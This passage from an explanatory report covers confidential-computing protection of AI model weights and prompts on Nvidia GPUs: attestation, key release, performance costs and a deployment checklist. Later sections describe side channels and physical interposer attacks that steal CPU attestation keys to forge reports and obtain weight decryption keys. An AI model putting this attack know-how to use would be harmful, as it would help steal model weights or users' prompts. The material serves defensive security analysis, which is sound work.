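|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable register values fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. Nvidia leaves some registers open so that the host can still manage the card, but it hasn't published what each one does. Gu and colleagues want Nvidia to explain why they have to stay open. The scan only tested reading, so it doesn't show whether the host can also write to those 1,042 registers.

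According to Nertney, the H100 closes every management path that could lead to a customer's data, leaving the BMC with only basic information about the card's health. It also disables JTAG, a standard connection for debugging chips, and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

The firewall alone would not stop a program on the GPU from copying the weights into unprotected memory, where the host could read them. So once one of the GPU's computing units has used protected memory, the hardware blocks it from accessing any other memory. Separate units called copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it as they do so.

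### Launching the VM and agreeing on keys

The hypervisor then launches the confidential VM. It still decides how much memory the VM gets and when the VM runs, but the CPU encrypts the VM's private memory with a temporary key that no other VM uses, and blocks the hypervisor from reading that memory. If the provider's engineers write the VM's memory to a file, they get ciphertext. DPUs and other devices can't read the private memory by DMA either, because the CPU lets them use only the pages that the VM has marked as shared. The company no longer has to rely on the hypervisor to restrict the devices' access correctly.

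Small processors inside the GPU control it. One of them, the Foundation Security Processor, boots from code built into the chip before the Nvidia driver in the VM starts the others. The driver places the next processor's firmware in ordinary system memory, where the host could tamper with it. The security processor copies the firmware into the GPU and checks Nvidia's digital signature, which nobody can forge without Nvidia's private key. If the signature is wrong, the firmware doesn't run. This check also stops someone from installing altered GPU firmware through the host or the BMC.

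The driver and the GPU now need to agree on a secret key, although the host can read every message between them. They use a method called Diffie-Hellman, shown here with small numbers. Both sides start with the public numbers 5 and 23. The driver picks a secret number, 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The GPU picks its own secret number, 3, divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The driver then divides 10⁷ by 23, and the GPU divides 17³ by 23. Both get a remainder of 14, the shared secret, which neither has sent. With numbers this small, the host could find the secrets by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

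The driver and the H100 derive the 44 keys that Gu and colleagues list from this shared secret. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, which use different keys for data entering and leaving the GPU.

Diffie-Hellman doesn't prove who is at the other end. A malicious host could agree on one key with the VM and another with the GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything it passed between them. It could also present the VM with a fake GPU emulated in software. The GPU therefore has to prove its identity.

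### Attestation and the key to the weights

When Nvidia makes an H100, it burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses, destroys every other copy, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. During attestation, the GPU uses its private key to support a signed report of its firmware and settings. Software called a verifier can then check the report.

The verifier sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU includes it in the report. This stops the host from reusing a report made before it changed something. The report has 64 slots for measurements, which are short fingerprints of firmware and settings. The GPU signs the report with a second key, which it calculates from the secret in its fuses and the fingerprints of its firmware. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the values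 Nvidia publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.

The CPU produces a similar report about the VM. The company needs both reports because a genuine GPU could be attached to a VM that the hypervisor altered before launch. Nvidia's online verification service can check the two reports together.

The provider controls the settings but can't forge the reports. If its engineers leave confidential mode off, switch on a debugging mode or load firmware with a known flaw, the company can see this in the reports and refuse to send the key. But the company has to trust Nvidia and the CPU's maker to have designed the hardware properly and kept their signing keys safe.

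*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now the security firm Irregular), describes how to deliver the key that decrypts the weights to the VM. The VM generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its signed report. The AI company's key-management service checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key, and sends the encrypted key back. The host relays it but can't decrypt it, because the matching private key is in the VM's protected memory.

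The cloud provider's own key-management service is the easiest to use, but an attacker who took over the company's cloud administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without touching the GPU. Running the service on the company's own machine avoids this, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is difficult to build one securely and to check attestation reports correctly. The company can also run the service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report on securing weights as effectively requiring this for SL4 and SL5.

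The VM uses the key to decrypt the weights file in its own protected memory, then encrypts the weights again before sending them to the GPU. As on an ordinary server, the page cache and the loading program may still contain plaintext copies. Root inside the VM can read these copies, but the host no longer can.

Corvex (2026), a US company that rents out GPU servers, advertises a product in which the plaintext weights never enter system memory. That would be stronger than the usual design, in which the VM holds sensitive data before sending it to the GPU, but the claim comes from a press release.

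### Following a prompt through the staging buffer

Once the weights are on the GPU, a user sends an 8,000-token prompt. Its token IDs are in the VM's private memory, which the GPU can't access. The VM has to pass them through a staging buffer, a piece of system memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all read.

The VM first encrypts the IDs using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. This method combines the key with a counter that changes for every message, so sending the same prompt twice produces different ciphertext. It also calculates an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the key, the counter and the whole message. The VM puts the ciphertext and the tag in the buffer.

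A copy engine in the GPU fetches the encrypted token IDs and their authentication tag over PCIe, recalculates the tag and compares it with the one it fetched. If they match, the engine writes the decrypted IDs to protected GPU memory. If the host has changed even one bit, the tags differ and the transfer fails.

Suppose this was message 41. If the host copies it and sends it again later, the GPU's counter is already at 42. The GPU checks the message using its own counter, so the old tag no longer matches. When the model produces a token, the copy engine encrypts the token's ID with a different key and returns it through the buffer in the same way.

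A host administrator who reads the buffer therefore gets ciphertext, as does someone who attaches a recorder to the PCIe link. The evidence for this part of the system is less direct than for the firewall. Gu and colleagues saw the driver hand the necessary keys to CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, but they couldn't watch CUDA use them because its code is closed. They inferred the steps for user data and weights from what the design requires and what they could see elsewhere.

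Newer hardware can work without the buffer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a method that makes the GPU part of the VM's protected environment and encrypts the PCIe link itself. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support it. Nvidia's GPUs support it starting with Blackwell, the generation after the H100's.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

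On the H100, data in protected GPU memory is plaintext, and the firewall controls access to it. Nvidia's engineers decided not to encrypt the HBM because it is in the same package as the GPU chip, where common tools such as interposers can't reach it.

Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, do not encrypt their memory. Corvex describes the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as "hardware-encrypted", and Asad and Grunseid make a similar claim, but both sources are wrong about Hopper. They may be confusing GPU memory encryption with the CPU's encryption of a confidential VM's memory, or with the encryption on the PCIe link.

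Nvidia's documents are less clear about whether Blackwell encrypts its GPU memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer to keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could suggest that both generations do. But Nertney used almost the same words in 2023 about the H100, whose HBM isn't encrypted, so the phrase doesn't establish that Blackwell's is. The 2025 paper also promises protection against interposers on PCIe and on DDR, the memory CPUs use, without mentioning HBM. It describes encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs as an improvement, and would probably have mentioned encrypted memory if Nvidia had added it. Until Nvidia states otherwise, a careful operator should assume that only access control protects Blackwell's memory, as with the H100.

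An attacker who controls the host through software has to send requests to the GPU, and the firewall rejects them before they reach the memory. While the firewall works, encrypting the memory makes no difference to this attacker. If the firewall had a flaw, encryption might provide a second barrier, but only if the GPU did not decrypt data for outside requests. A memory controller that decrypted everything it read would still return plaintext to the attacker.

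Physically probing the HBM inside the GPU package is risky, but it bypasses the firewall, so an attacker who managed it could read the weights unless the memory is encrypted. System memory is easier to tap, which is one reason CPUs encrypt a confidential VM's memory.

### Using several GPUs

The smaller model fits on one H100, which is the simplest case. Confidential mode on Hopper originally allowed only one GPU per VM, so Gu and colleagues tested one of their eight H100s.

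Some services still have this limit. According to Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*, a protected machine in Google's service for running containers must have exactly one 80 GB H100 and a CPU with Intel TDX. The company's 140 GB model wouldn't fit on that GPU. Compressed to one byte per weight, it would take 70 GB and leave room for the KV caches of only three 8,000-token prompts.

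| Hardware | GPUs that one customer can protect together | Traffic between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard confidential mode | 1 | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8, the whole server | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell, HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Rubin, Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Protected, according to Nvidia |

For larger models on Hopper, Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Traffic to and from the CPU still goes through encrypted staging buffers, but the GPUs exchange data with each other over NVLink in plaintext because Nvidia left out encryption there for speed.

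The host's software can't capture NVLink traffic by reading its own memory, and the attestation reports cover the switches as well as the GPUs. Someone with physical access would have to tap the links between the GPUs and switches. Those links carry partial results from each layer, which could help reconstruct a prompt.

Protected PCIe requires all eight GPUs, so neither Hopper mode supports the company's original setup of four H100s in one VM. The company would have to rent the whole server or move to Blackwell, where up to eight GPUs can share a VM and NVLink traffic is encrypted.

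Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the links between them. This matters for the largest models, which may need more memory than eight GPUs have. The description comes from a product page, and outside researchers have not yet examined Rubin's protection as closely as Gu and colleagues examined the H100's.

### What the protection costs

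A GPU in confidential mode multiplies numbers as fast as usual because it works on plaintext inside the chip. Delays occur because the CPU has to encrypt or sign each set of instructions it sends to the GPU, and data moving between them has to pass through the staging buffer.

Early software for the H100 moved only about 4 GB of encrypted data a second between the CPU and the GPU. At that rate, the small model's 16 GB of weights take four seconds to load, which hardly matters on a server that runs for weeks. Offloaded KV caches are more of a problem. Bringing 2.6 GB of cache back from system memory takes 0.65 seconds at 4 GB a second, but about 0.05 seconds at the unencrypted speed that Yin and Wang measured on a B300. Users might notice the longer delay at the start of every reply that depends on an offloaded cache.

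Nvidia measured how much throughput a B300 server loses in confidential mode. It ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights stored at one byte each, in a VM protected by Intel TDX. Each reply was 1,024 tokens long. These are the vendor's own figures:

| Requests at the same time | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
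| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average performance loss is 3.9%. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 tests reached that level. At the worst loss, 7.5%, an operator would need about 108 GPUs to do the work of 100.

Longer prompts mostly led to smaller losses, probably because they give the GPU more computation for each set of instructions. Nvidia doesn't explain why the loss with short prompts peaks at 128 requests. It also lists the time users wait for the first token among its measurements but leaves it out of the published table. Slow transfers of prompts and caches would be most noticeable in that measurement.

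Nvidia's results depend partly on recent changes to the serving software. In confidential mode, copies that normally run in the background can delay the program that schedules requests, so one change keeps a frequent copy from doing this. Another helps the software choose the fastest version of each calculation, which is otherwise difficult because the usual timers are unreliable in this mode. Systems running older software may slow down more.

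Asad and Grunseid's loss of 1 to 3%, also on Blackwell GPUs, is similar, though neither they nor Nvidia are independent testers.

### When the owner, the cloud and the user are different parties

Like the company, a hospital that uses the company's model through the cloud has secrets to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic start from this situation, in which the model's owner wants to hide the weights from the cloud provider and the user, while the user wants to hide the prompts from the cloud provider and the model's owner. They treat these as separate goals because a system can achieve one without the other.

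Attested key release can achieve the first goal. The cloud stores only encrypted weights, the hospital receives only answers, and the key goes to a VM running a program the company has approved.

Prompts need separate protection, because whoever runs an ordinary gateway can read them before they reach the protected VM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the user's computer check the VM's attestation report itself, then encrypt the prompt with a key from that report. Only the program inside the VM can decrypt the prompt, so the cloud passes on only ciphertext.

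That program is still a risk to the hospital because it reads every prompt. If the company builds it alone, the hospital can't rule out a hidden function that sends prompts back to the company. If the cloud provider builds it, the company can't rule out one that leaks its weights. An attestation report doesn't rule out either leak, because it identifies the program that is running but doesn't show whether it contains such a function.

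Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting everyone inspect the source code. The program only has to load and run a model, so it needn't contain secrets, and the same program can serve many models. To confirm that the running program matches the code, each party can compile the code independently and compare the result with the attested version. This works only if the same code always produces exactly the same file, which takes some effort to arrange.

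| Arrangement | Can the cloud read the weights? | Can the cloud read the prompts? | Can the model's owner read the prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server that the owner rents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential mode, with a gateway run by the cloud | No | Yes | Only if the program leaks them |
| Confidential mode, with prompts encrypted all the way to the owner's program | No | No | Yes, if the owner adds code to do so |
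| The same, with a program that every party has checked | No | No | No |

These answers assume that the hardware works as designed and that nobody can log in to the VM. If the company's engineers have root there, they can read the prompts even if the original program did not expose them.

Cohere's Model Vault is a protected hosting product in which Cohere supplies the model and runs the service for the customer. Confidential computing can keep the company that owns the servers from reading Cohere's weights or the customer's prompts. To keep Cohere from reading the prompts as well, customers need some way to check the software that Cohere puts inside the protected environment.

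If the hospital runs the model on its own premises, only the weights need protection from its administrators. The company can deliver a sealed VM with no login for them, and release the key only if attestation shows that nobody has changed the VM. The administrators can still switch off the server or delete the VM, since confidential mode doesn't guarantee availability.

Some AI chips have no confidential mode. For these chips, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a workaround in which the CPU or hypervisor gives only the protected environment access to the chip. They note that this isn't completely secure, because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

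### How widely frontier developers use it

The clearest public examples are models that run on customers' premises. Nvidia announced that Google would offer its Gemini models on customers' own Blackwell servers, where confidential mode would protect both the customers' prompts and Google's model. Nvidia also says that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, is working with the computer maker Dell to protect its weights in the same kind of setting.

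Apple wants to protect prompts. Nvidia says Apple will use confidential GPUs to expand Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop.

Much of the evidence for cloud use concerns plans. CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI developers, announced in October 2026 that it "intends" to offer confidential computing on Rubin servers, starting with some bare-metal machines. Nvidia is promoting a bare-metal version to frontier developers, who would run and verify dedicated servers themselves while keeping the hardware's owner out. In March 2026, Corvex claimed to be among the first companies to use confidential mode in production on HGX B200 servers, so such use was probably still rare at the time.

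VentureBeat cites a survey in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting confidential computing. That figure covers the technology in general, which businesses used on CPUs long before GPUs supported it, and "adopting" can include a small trial.

Anthropic helped write a paper with a detailed design for such a system, but the paper doesn't claim that Claude models run on one. No frontier developer appears to have published what share of its cloud inference runs in confidential mode. Someone using a popular chatbot's ordinary website therefore can't assume that the host is unable to read the conversation.

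## What confidential GPU mode leaves exposed, and how to check a deployment

Confidential GPU mode stops the host from using its ordinary control of the server to read weights and prompts, but other routes stay open. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its guide to protected VMs, lists the threats outside its scope: malicious guest images, vulnerable inference code, logging by the application, compromised attestation or key-release administrators, side channels, physical attacks and denial of service.

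### What each exclusion could leak

A guest image is the file a VM starts from, and it contains the VM's operating system and programs. A function the company hid in this image could send the hospital's prompts out of the VM without causing attestation to fail.

An accidental flaw in the inference code can do the same damage. The program that serves the model has to accept text from strangers, and an attacker could exploit the right flaw to run commands inside the VM and read the weights and other users' prompts.

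A program that logs full requests for troubleshooting copies prompts out of protected memory, perhaps to a log server that dozens of employees can search. In the edition of *Trust & Threat Model* for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many servers, Nvidia relies on the cluster's operator to keep sensitive content out of the logs.

Someone who took over a key-release administrator's account could approve a VM of their own and decrypt the weights there.

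Side channels leak information indirectly, through timing, message sizes, memory use or power consumption. If a service sends each token of a reply in its own encrypted message, anyone watching the network can estimate each token's length, which narrows down what the reply could be. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the encrypted version of Model Vault, also warns that observers can see when requests arrive and which model a customer calls.

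Someone who installs a device between the CPU and its memory may be able to steal the key that the CPU's attestation depends on and use it to obtain the weights. The host can also deny service by shutting down the hospital's model, though this leaks no data.

Better chips could reduce side channels and physical attacks. They can't stop an approved program from writing prompts to a log.

### What the host sees between the VM and the GPU

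Gu and colleagues looked for leaks between a confidential VM and a single H100. They added monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers and inspected the shared staging buffers from the hypervisor, as a malicious host could. They found six types of data path:

| Data path | What it carries | What the host can learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Instructions from the driver, and replies | Most message metadata, some of which it can alter |
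| Memory transfers through the same processor | Small reads and writes by the driver | Whether a transfer is large, from its timing |
| Memory fault reports | Errors such as reading an invalid address | When the GPU logs a new fault |
| Unified virtual memory | Data that moves automatically between CPU and GPU memory | Some queue positions and completion signals |
| Memory erasure | Orders to wipe freed memory | The orders, and completion signals it can alter |
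| CUDA | Weights, prompts and the GPU's programs | Unknown, because the code is closed |

The most serious confirmed leak involves the driver's commands. The driver encrypts the body of each command but leaves the header in plaintext. The shared memory also contains an unencrypted table of 129 addresses, one for the table itself and 64 each for the command queue and the reply queue. A host that finds the table can locate every message and follow the driver's activity. It can also change the pointers that mark the next message to read or write. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker could change these pointers to repeat, skip or reorder commands, although encryption still protects the body of each command.

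Researchers recorded all 4,394 memory transfers that the driver made through the control processor during one VM's lifetime, to test whether timing reveals a transfer's size. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took much longer, so a host with a timer could tell large transfers from small ones. These transfers belong to the driver, so their sizes don't directly reveal a prompt's length. The host can probably estimate the prompt's length anyway, because AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext.

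The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory, so the host can't change them, but the signal that reports completion is unprotected. A host might be able to get the driver to accept a false completion signal before the GPU has erased the memory. The old data would still be behind the firewall, which limits what the host could gain.

Gu and colleagues didn't recover weights or prompts from any of these paths or demonstrate a change to a model's answers. But they couldn't assess the closed CUDA path, which carries the data that matters most. Cohere acknowledges a similar limit in its own service, where some platform firmware is closed source. Attestation can prove that the firmware is genuine and identify the running version, but customers can't inspect it for flaws.

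Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the metadata and making transfer times less revealing. They reported their findings to Nvidia's security team, but Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a response. They tested driver versions 550 and 570, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Side channels in the CPU and GPU

The host can also watch how a VM uses memory. AMD's security bulletin *TDXRay* describes a tool that runs on the host and traces which memory an Intel TDX VM accesses, down to a single cache line, usually 64 bytes. The trace could reveal some of the words in a prompt without decrypting anything, because a tokeniser looks up pieces of text in a table, and the places it reads can depend on the prompt.

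AMD considers the tool's methods known and outside its threat model. It advises developers to write constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses don't depend on secret data. This is standard practice for encryption software, but much harder to apply to all the code that handles a prompt.

Some attacks infer data from changes in the encrypted memory that holds it. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights this way. So encrypting a VM's memory doesn't always hide the weights in it from an attacker who lacks the key.

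Sharing a GPU with other customers can be a risk. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one card into partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (2026) describes two ways information leaks between partitions on systems such as the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. An attacker on one partition could learn something about another customer's CPU work even if that customer wasn't using the GPU. Nvidia acknowledged the findings. Renting the whole chip avoids sharing it with other customers.

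Chips also give off electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers they process. *Kraken* (2026) reports improved ways to extract weights from signals measured close to a chip. In a separate proof of concept, the researchers detected leakage from a language model on an RTX 4090, a consumer card, from farther away. Detecting leakage is still far from copying a complete model in a data centre. A thief would have less to extract if the victim had fine-tuned only a small set of an open model's weights, because the thief could download the rest.

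### Physical attacks on confidential VMs

Attacks on the CPU side of the system have been more successful. In 2025, researchers published three that use interposers against the encrypted system memory of confidential VMs. These attacks also affect SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program, or enclave, instead of a whole VM.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
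|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 servers with SGX or SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Plaintext from SGX, and a backdoored SEV-SNP VM that passed attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 servers with SGX | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 servers with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | The Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP VM |
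| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | The seed for the chip's attestation keys |

Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the CPU's checks. An attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind the research, says the attack needs only limited access to the motherboard.

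According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the researchers used this to recover plaintext by recording ciphertext from a victim's enclave and replaying it into one of their own, where the CPU decrypted it. Against SEV-SNP, they recorded the encrypted fingerprint of a legitimate VM and replayed it while launching a backdoored one. AMD's security processor then attested the backdoored VM as genuine. If the company released its key to that VM, the attacker could read the weights.

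Keysight wrote on 22 October 2025 that these weaknesses did not directly apply to DDR5 or Intel TDX. Six days later, Intel and AMD published notices about TEE.fail, an attack that affects both. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

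The attack works because current server CPUs encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext until the key changes. The interposer can therefore reveal when a value repeats, though it can't decrypt the memory.

That was enough to steal a signing key. Intel's attestation software needs a secret random number for each signature. It splits the number into small pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table would have 16 entries and a 256-bit number would take 64 lookups. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry and matched the one used at each step to work out the secret number. The private key can be calculated from that number and the finished signature, so they needed to observe only one signature.

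The same method would be much less useful for copying weights directly. The CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each containing eight 16-bit weights. Eight weights have far too many possible combinations to record a ciphertext for each one.

TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system. The interposer can watch only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the attacker has to make the system put the target data on that channel. Schneier (2025) says in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes. A cloud engineer with root but no access to the building couldn't do this alone, and neither could a technician without root. The hospital's administrators could do it on their own server because they have both root and physical access.

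*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in 2026, the same year as DDRop, demonstrates an attack that needs no interposer. The attack uses a firmware flaw to run code on the security processor of AMD's EPYC Milan chips, then reads the secret seed from the chip's fuses. AMD derives a chip's attestation keys from this seed and the firmware version, so someone who steals the seed could presumably sign reports for any version, including one that fixes the flaw. Milan is an older generation, but the result weakens the argument that attackers always need to open the server.

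### How a stolen CPU key undermines the GPU

These attacks worked without breaking into the GPU or extracting its private key, because the GPU's attestation depends on the CPU's. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected containers, describes the CPU as the "attestation trust anchor". The GPU's attestation can show that it is a genuine H100 in confidential mode, but the CPU's attestation is needed to show that this proof is coming from a genuine VM and not from a program on an ordinary computer.

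With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's part of the attestation. They then presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. Two applications, including a chat interface for language models, accepted the evidence even though the work ran with no hardware protection.

If an attacker did this to the company, its key-management service would receive valid reports and send the weights' key to the attacker. The attacker could then decrypt a copy of the weights file on an ordinary computer, without having to breach the firewall around GPU memory.

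Some systems tie the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a VM that puts the GPU's report inside the CPU's report before the CPU signs it. This makes it harder for a host to combine reports from different machines, but someone with the CPU's signing key can forge the CPU's report and put any GPU report inside it.

An attacker could steal the key from a server other than the one that runs the model. For example, they could buy a server with a genuine Intel CPU, extract the CPU's key at home and use it to impersonate a protected machine. Guards at the company's chosen data centre wouldn't prevent this if the key-management service accepted any genuine Intel CPU. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to request the key that decrypts them, both of which a malicious cloud provider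 would have.

### The vendors' position

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Existing CPUs would be hard to fix anyway. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes a CPU's internal instructions, can't alter the memory encryption engine.

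Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers resisted this type of attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that these chips changed one of the encryption inputs on every write, so repeated data produced different ciphertext. But they protected at most 512 MB of memory, and Intel dropped the method as it extended SGX to about a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues say that combining the stronger encryption with that much memory needs more research.

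Schneier rejects the vendors' position, arguing that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. A cloud customer can reasonably expect protection against the company that owns the server, which can open the machine. Asad and Grunseid say confidential computing shuts out people with physical access, but that claim is too strong after TEE.fail.

The vendors' position makes more sense for a large cloud whose owner isn't the suspected attacker. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because someone has to install the interposer. Confidential mode still protects those machines against a stolen administrator password or a compromised hypervisor. It gives the company much weaker protection when a customer keeps the server in its own building. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report on securing weights requires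 protection against physical attacks at SL4 and SL5. That requirement would be hard to meet on current Intel and AMD servers through memory encryption alone.

Customers can at least restrict which CPUs receive the key. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are starting to check a machine's location, or to accept only specific CPUs known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it operates. These methods stop a thief from using a key extracted from just any CPU, but customers must trust whoever vouches for the location.

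### What a valid signature can't reveal

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets model owners set the conditions under which a customer's hardware may decrypt their weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange, which is a form of the attested key release explained earlier. A key broker issues a single-use challenge, checks the signed evidence that comes back, and withholds the key if anything doesn't match.

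A thief who has extracted a CPU's attestation key can pass the broker's checks. The thief signs the challenge on the spot, so the response is fresh, copies the approved program's fingerprint, and presents the genuine certificates that the CPU's maker issued for that chip. The broker also checks whether anyone has revoked those certificates, but nobody revokes a certificate until they suspect a theft.

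The broker therefore releases the key to the weights. The signature proves that the signer had the CPU's private key, but not whether the signer was the CPU or a thief. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and points to the research on physical attacks. The standard also lets owners withdraw access later, which can stop future key releases but can't retrieve weights someone has already copied.

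OPAQUE's public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the public suite can pass without any cryptographic check of a GPU. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in two clouds, but a company that adopts the standard still has to test the machine it plans to use.

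### Checking a deployment in six steps

The order of the steps matters because passing a later one provides little assurance if an earlier one fails. Someone protecting only the weights can be less strict about steps 4 and 5, which mainly concern prompts.

1. Check that confidential mode is on for both the CPU and the GPU. Ask for signed reports from the machine that will run the model, made in response to a random number that you supply. There should be evidence for every GPU, and the CPU's report should be bound to it. Fail the deployment if the provider offers only a CPU report, a screenshot or a compliance certificate, or if any report shows a debugging mode. A confidential VM with an ordinary GPU leaves the weights readable in GPU memory.

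2. Find out who verifies the attestation. Ask for the verifier's name, the measurements it accepts and a record of it rejecting a machine with the wrong software. Cohere uses Intel's verification service, and the customer's own software checks the result before it sends any data. Fail the deployment if the host's operator is the only one who checks the reports, or if the service carries on after a failed check. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware*, for example, a failed check stops the VM from launching and leaves its disk encrypted.

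3. Establish who can release the keys. Ask for the release policy, the accounts that can change it, and logs of both policy changes and key releases. Nvidia's division of duties keeps the people who release keys from administering the host or the VM by default. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key-management service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. Fail the deployment if a host administrator can edit the policy, or if one stolen account is enough to approve a new VM.

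4. Find where the TLS connection ends. Ask for a diagram of the request's route, and for proof that the key protecting the prompt belongs to the attested VM. A padlock in the browser doesn't show this. In Cohere's service, the customer encrypts each request with a key generated inside the protected environment, so the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, handles only ciphertext. Fail the deployment for confidential prompts if a gateway or load balancer outside the protected environment decrypts them.

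5. Look at what the service logs. Ask for the logging settings, the retention periods and the rules for crash dumps and offloaded KV caches. Then send a prompt with an unusual made-up phrase and ask the provider to search its logs and storage for it. Finding nothing doesn't prove that no copy exists, so the logging settings should be part of the software that attestation covers. Fail the deployment if the phrase turns up in plaintext outside the protected VM, or if an operator can switch on full logging without changing the attested measurements.

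6. Ask who can touch the machine. The provider should name the data centre's operator, the roles with access to the racks, and the procedure for replacing memory modules. It should also show how the key-release policy recognises CPUs in that building. Restrictions on remote logins, such as those in AWS's Nitro system, are useful but don't answer this question. Fail the deployment if the provider can't say where the server is, if one person can both control the host and open it unsupervised, or if the policy accepts any genuine CPU.

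The hospital's own server would probably fail the sixth step even if it passed the other five, because the hospital's administrators control the host and can open the case. The company could put the server in a data centre that neither party runs, or license the hospital a model whose theft the company could tolerate.
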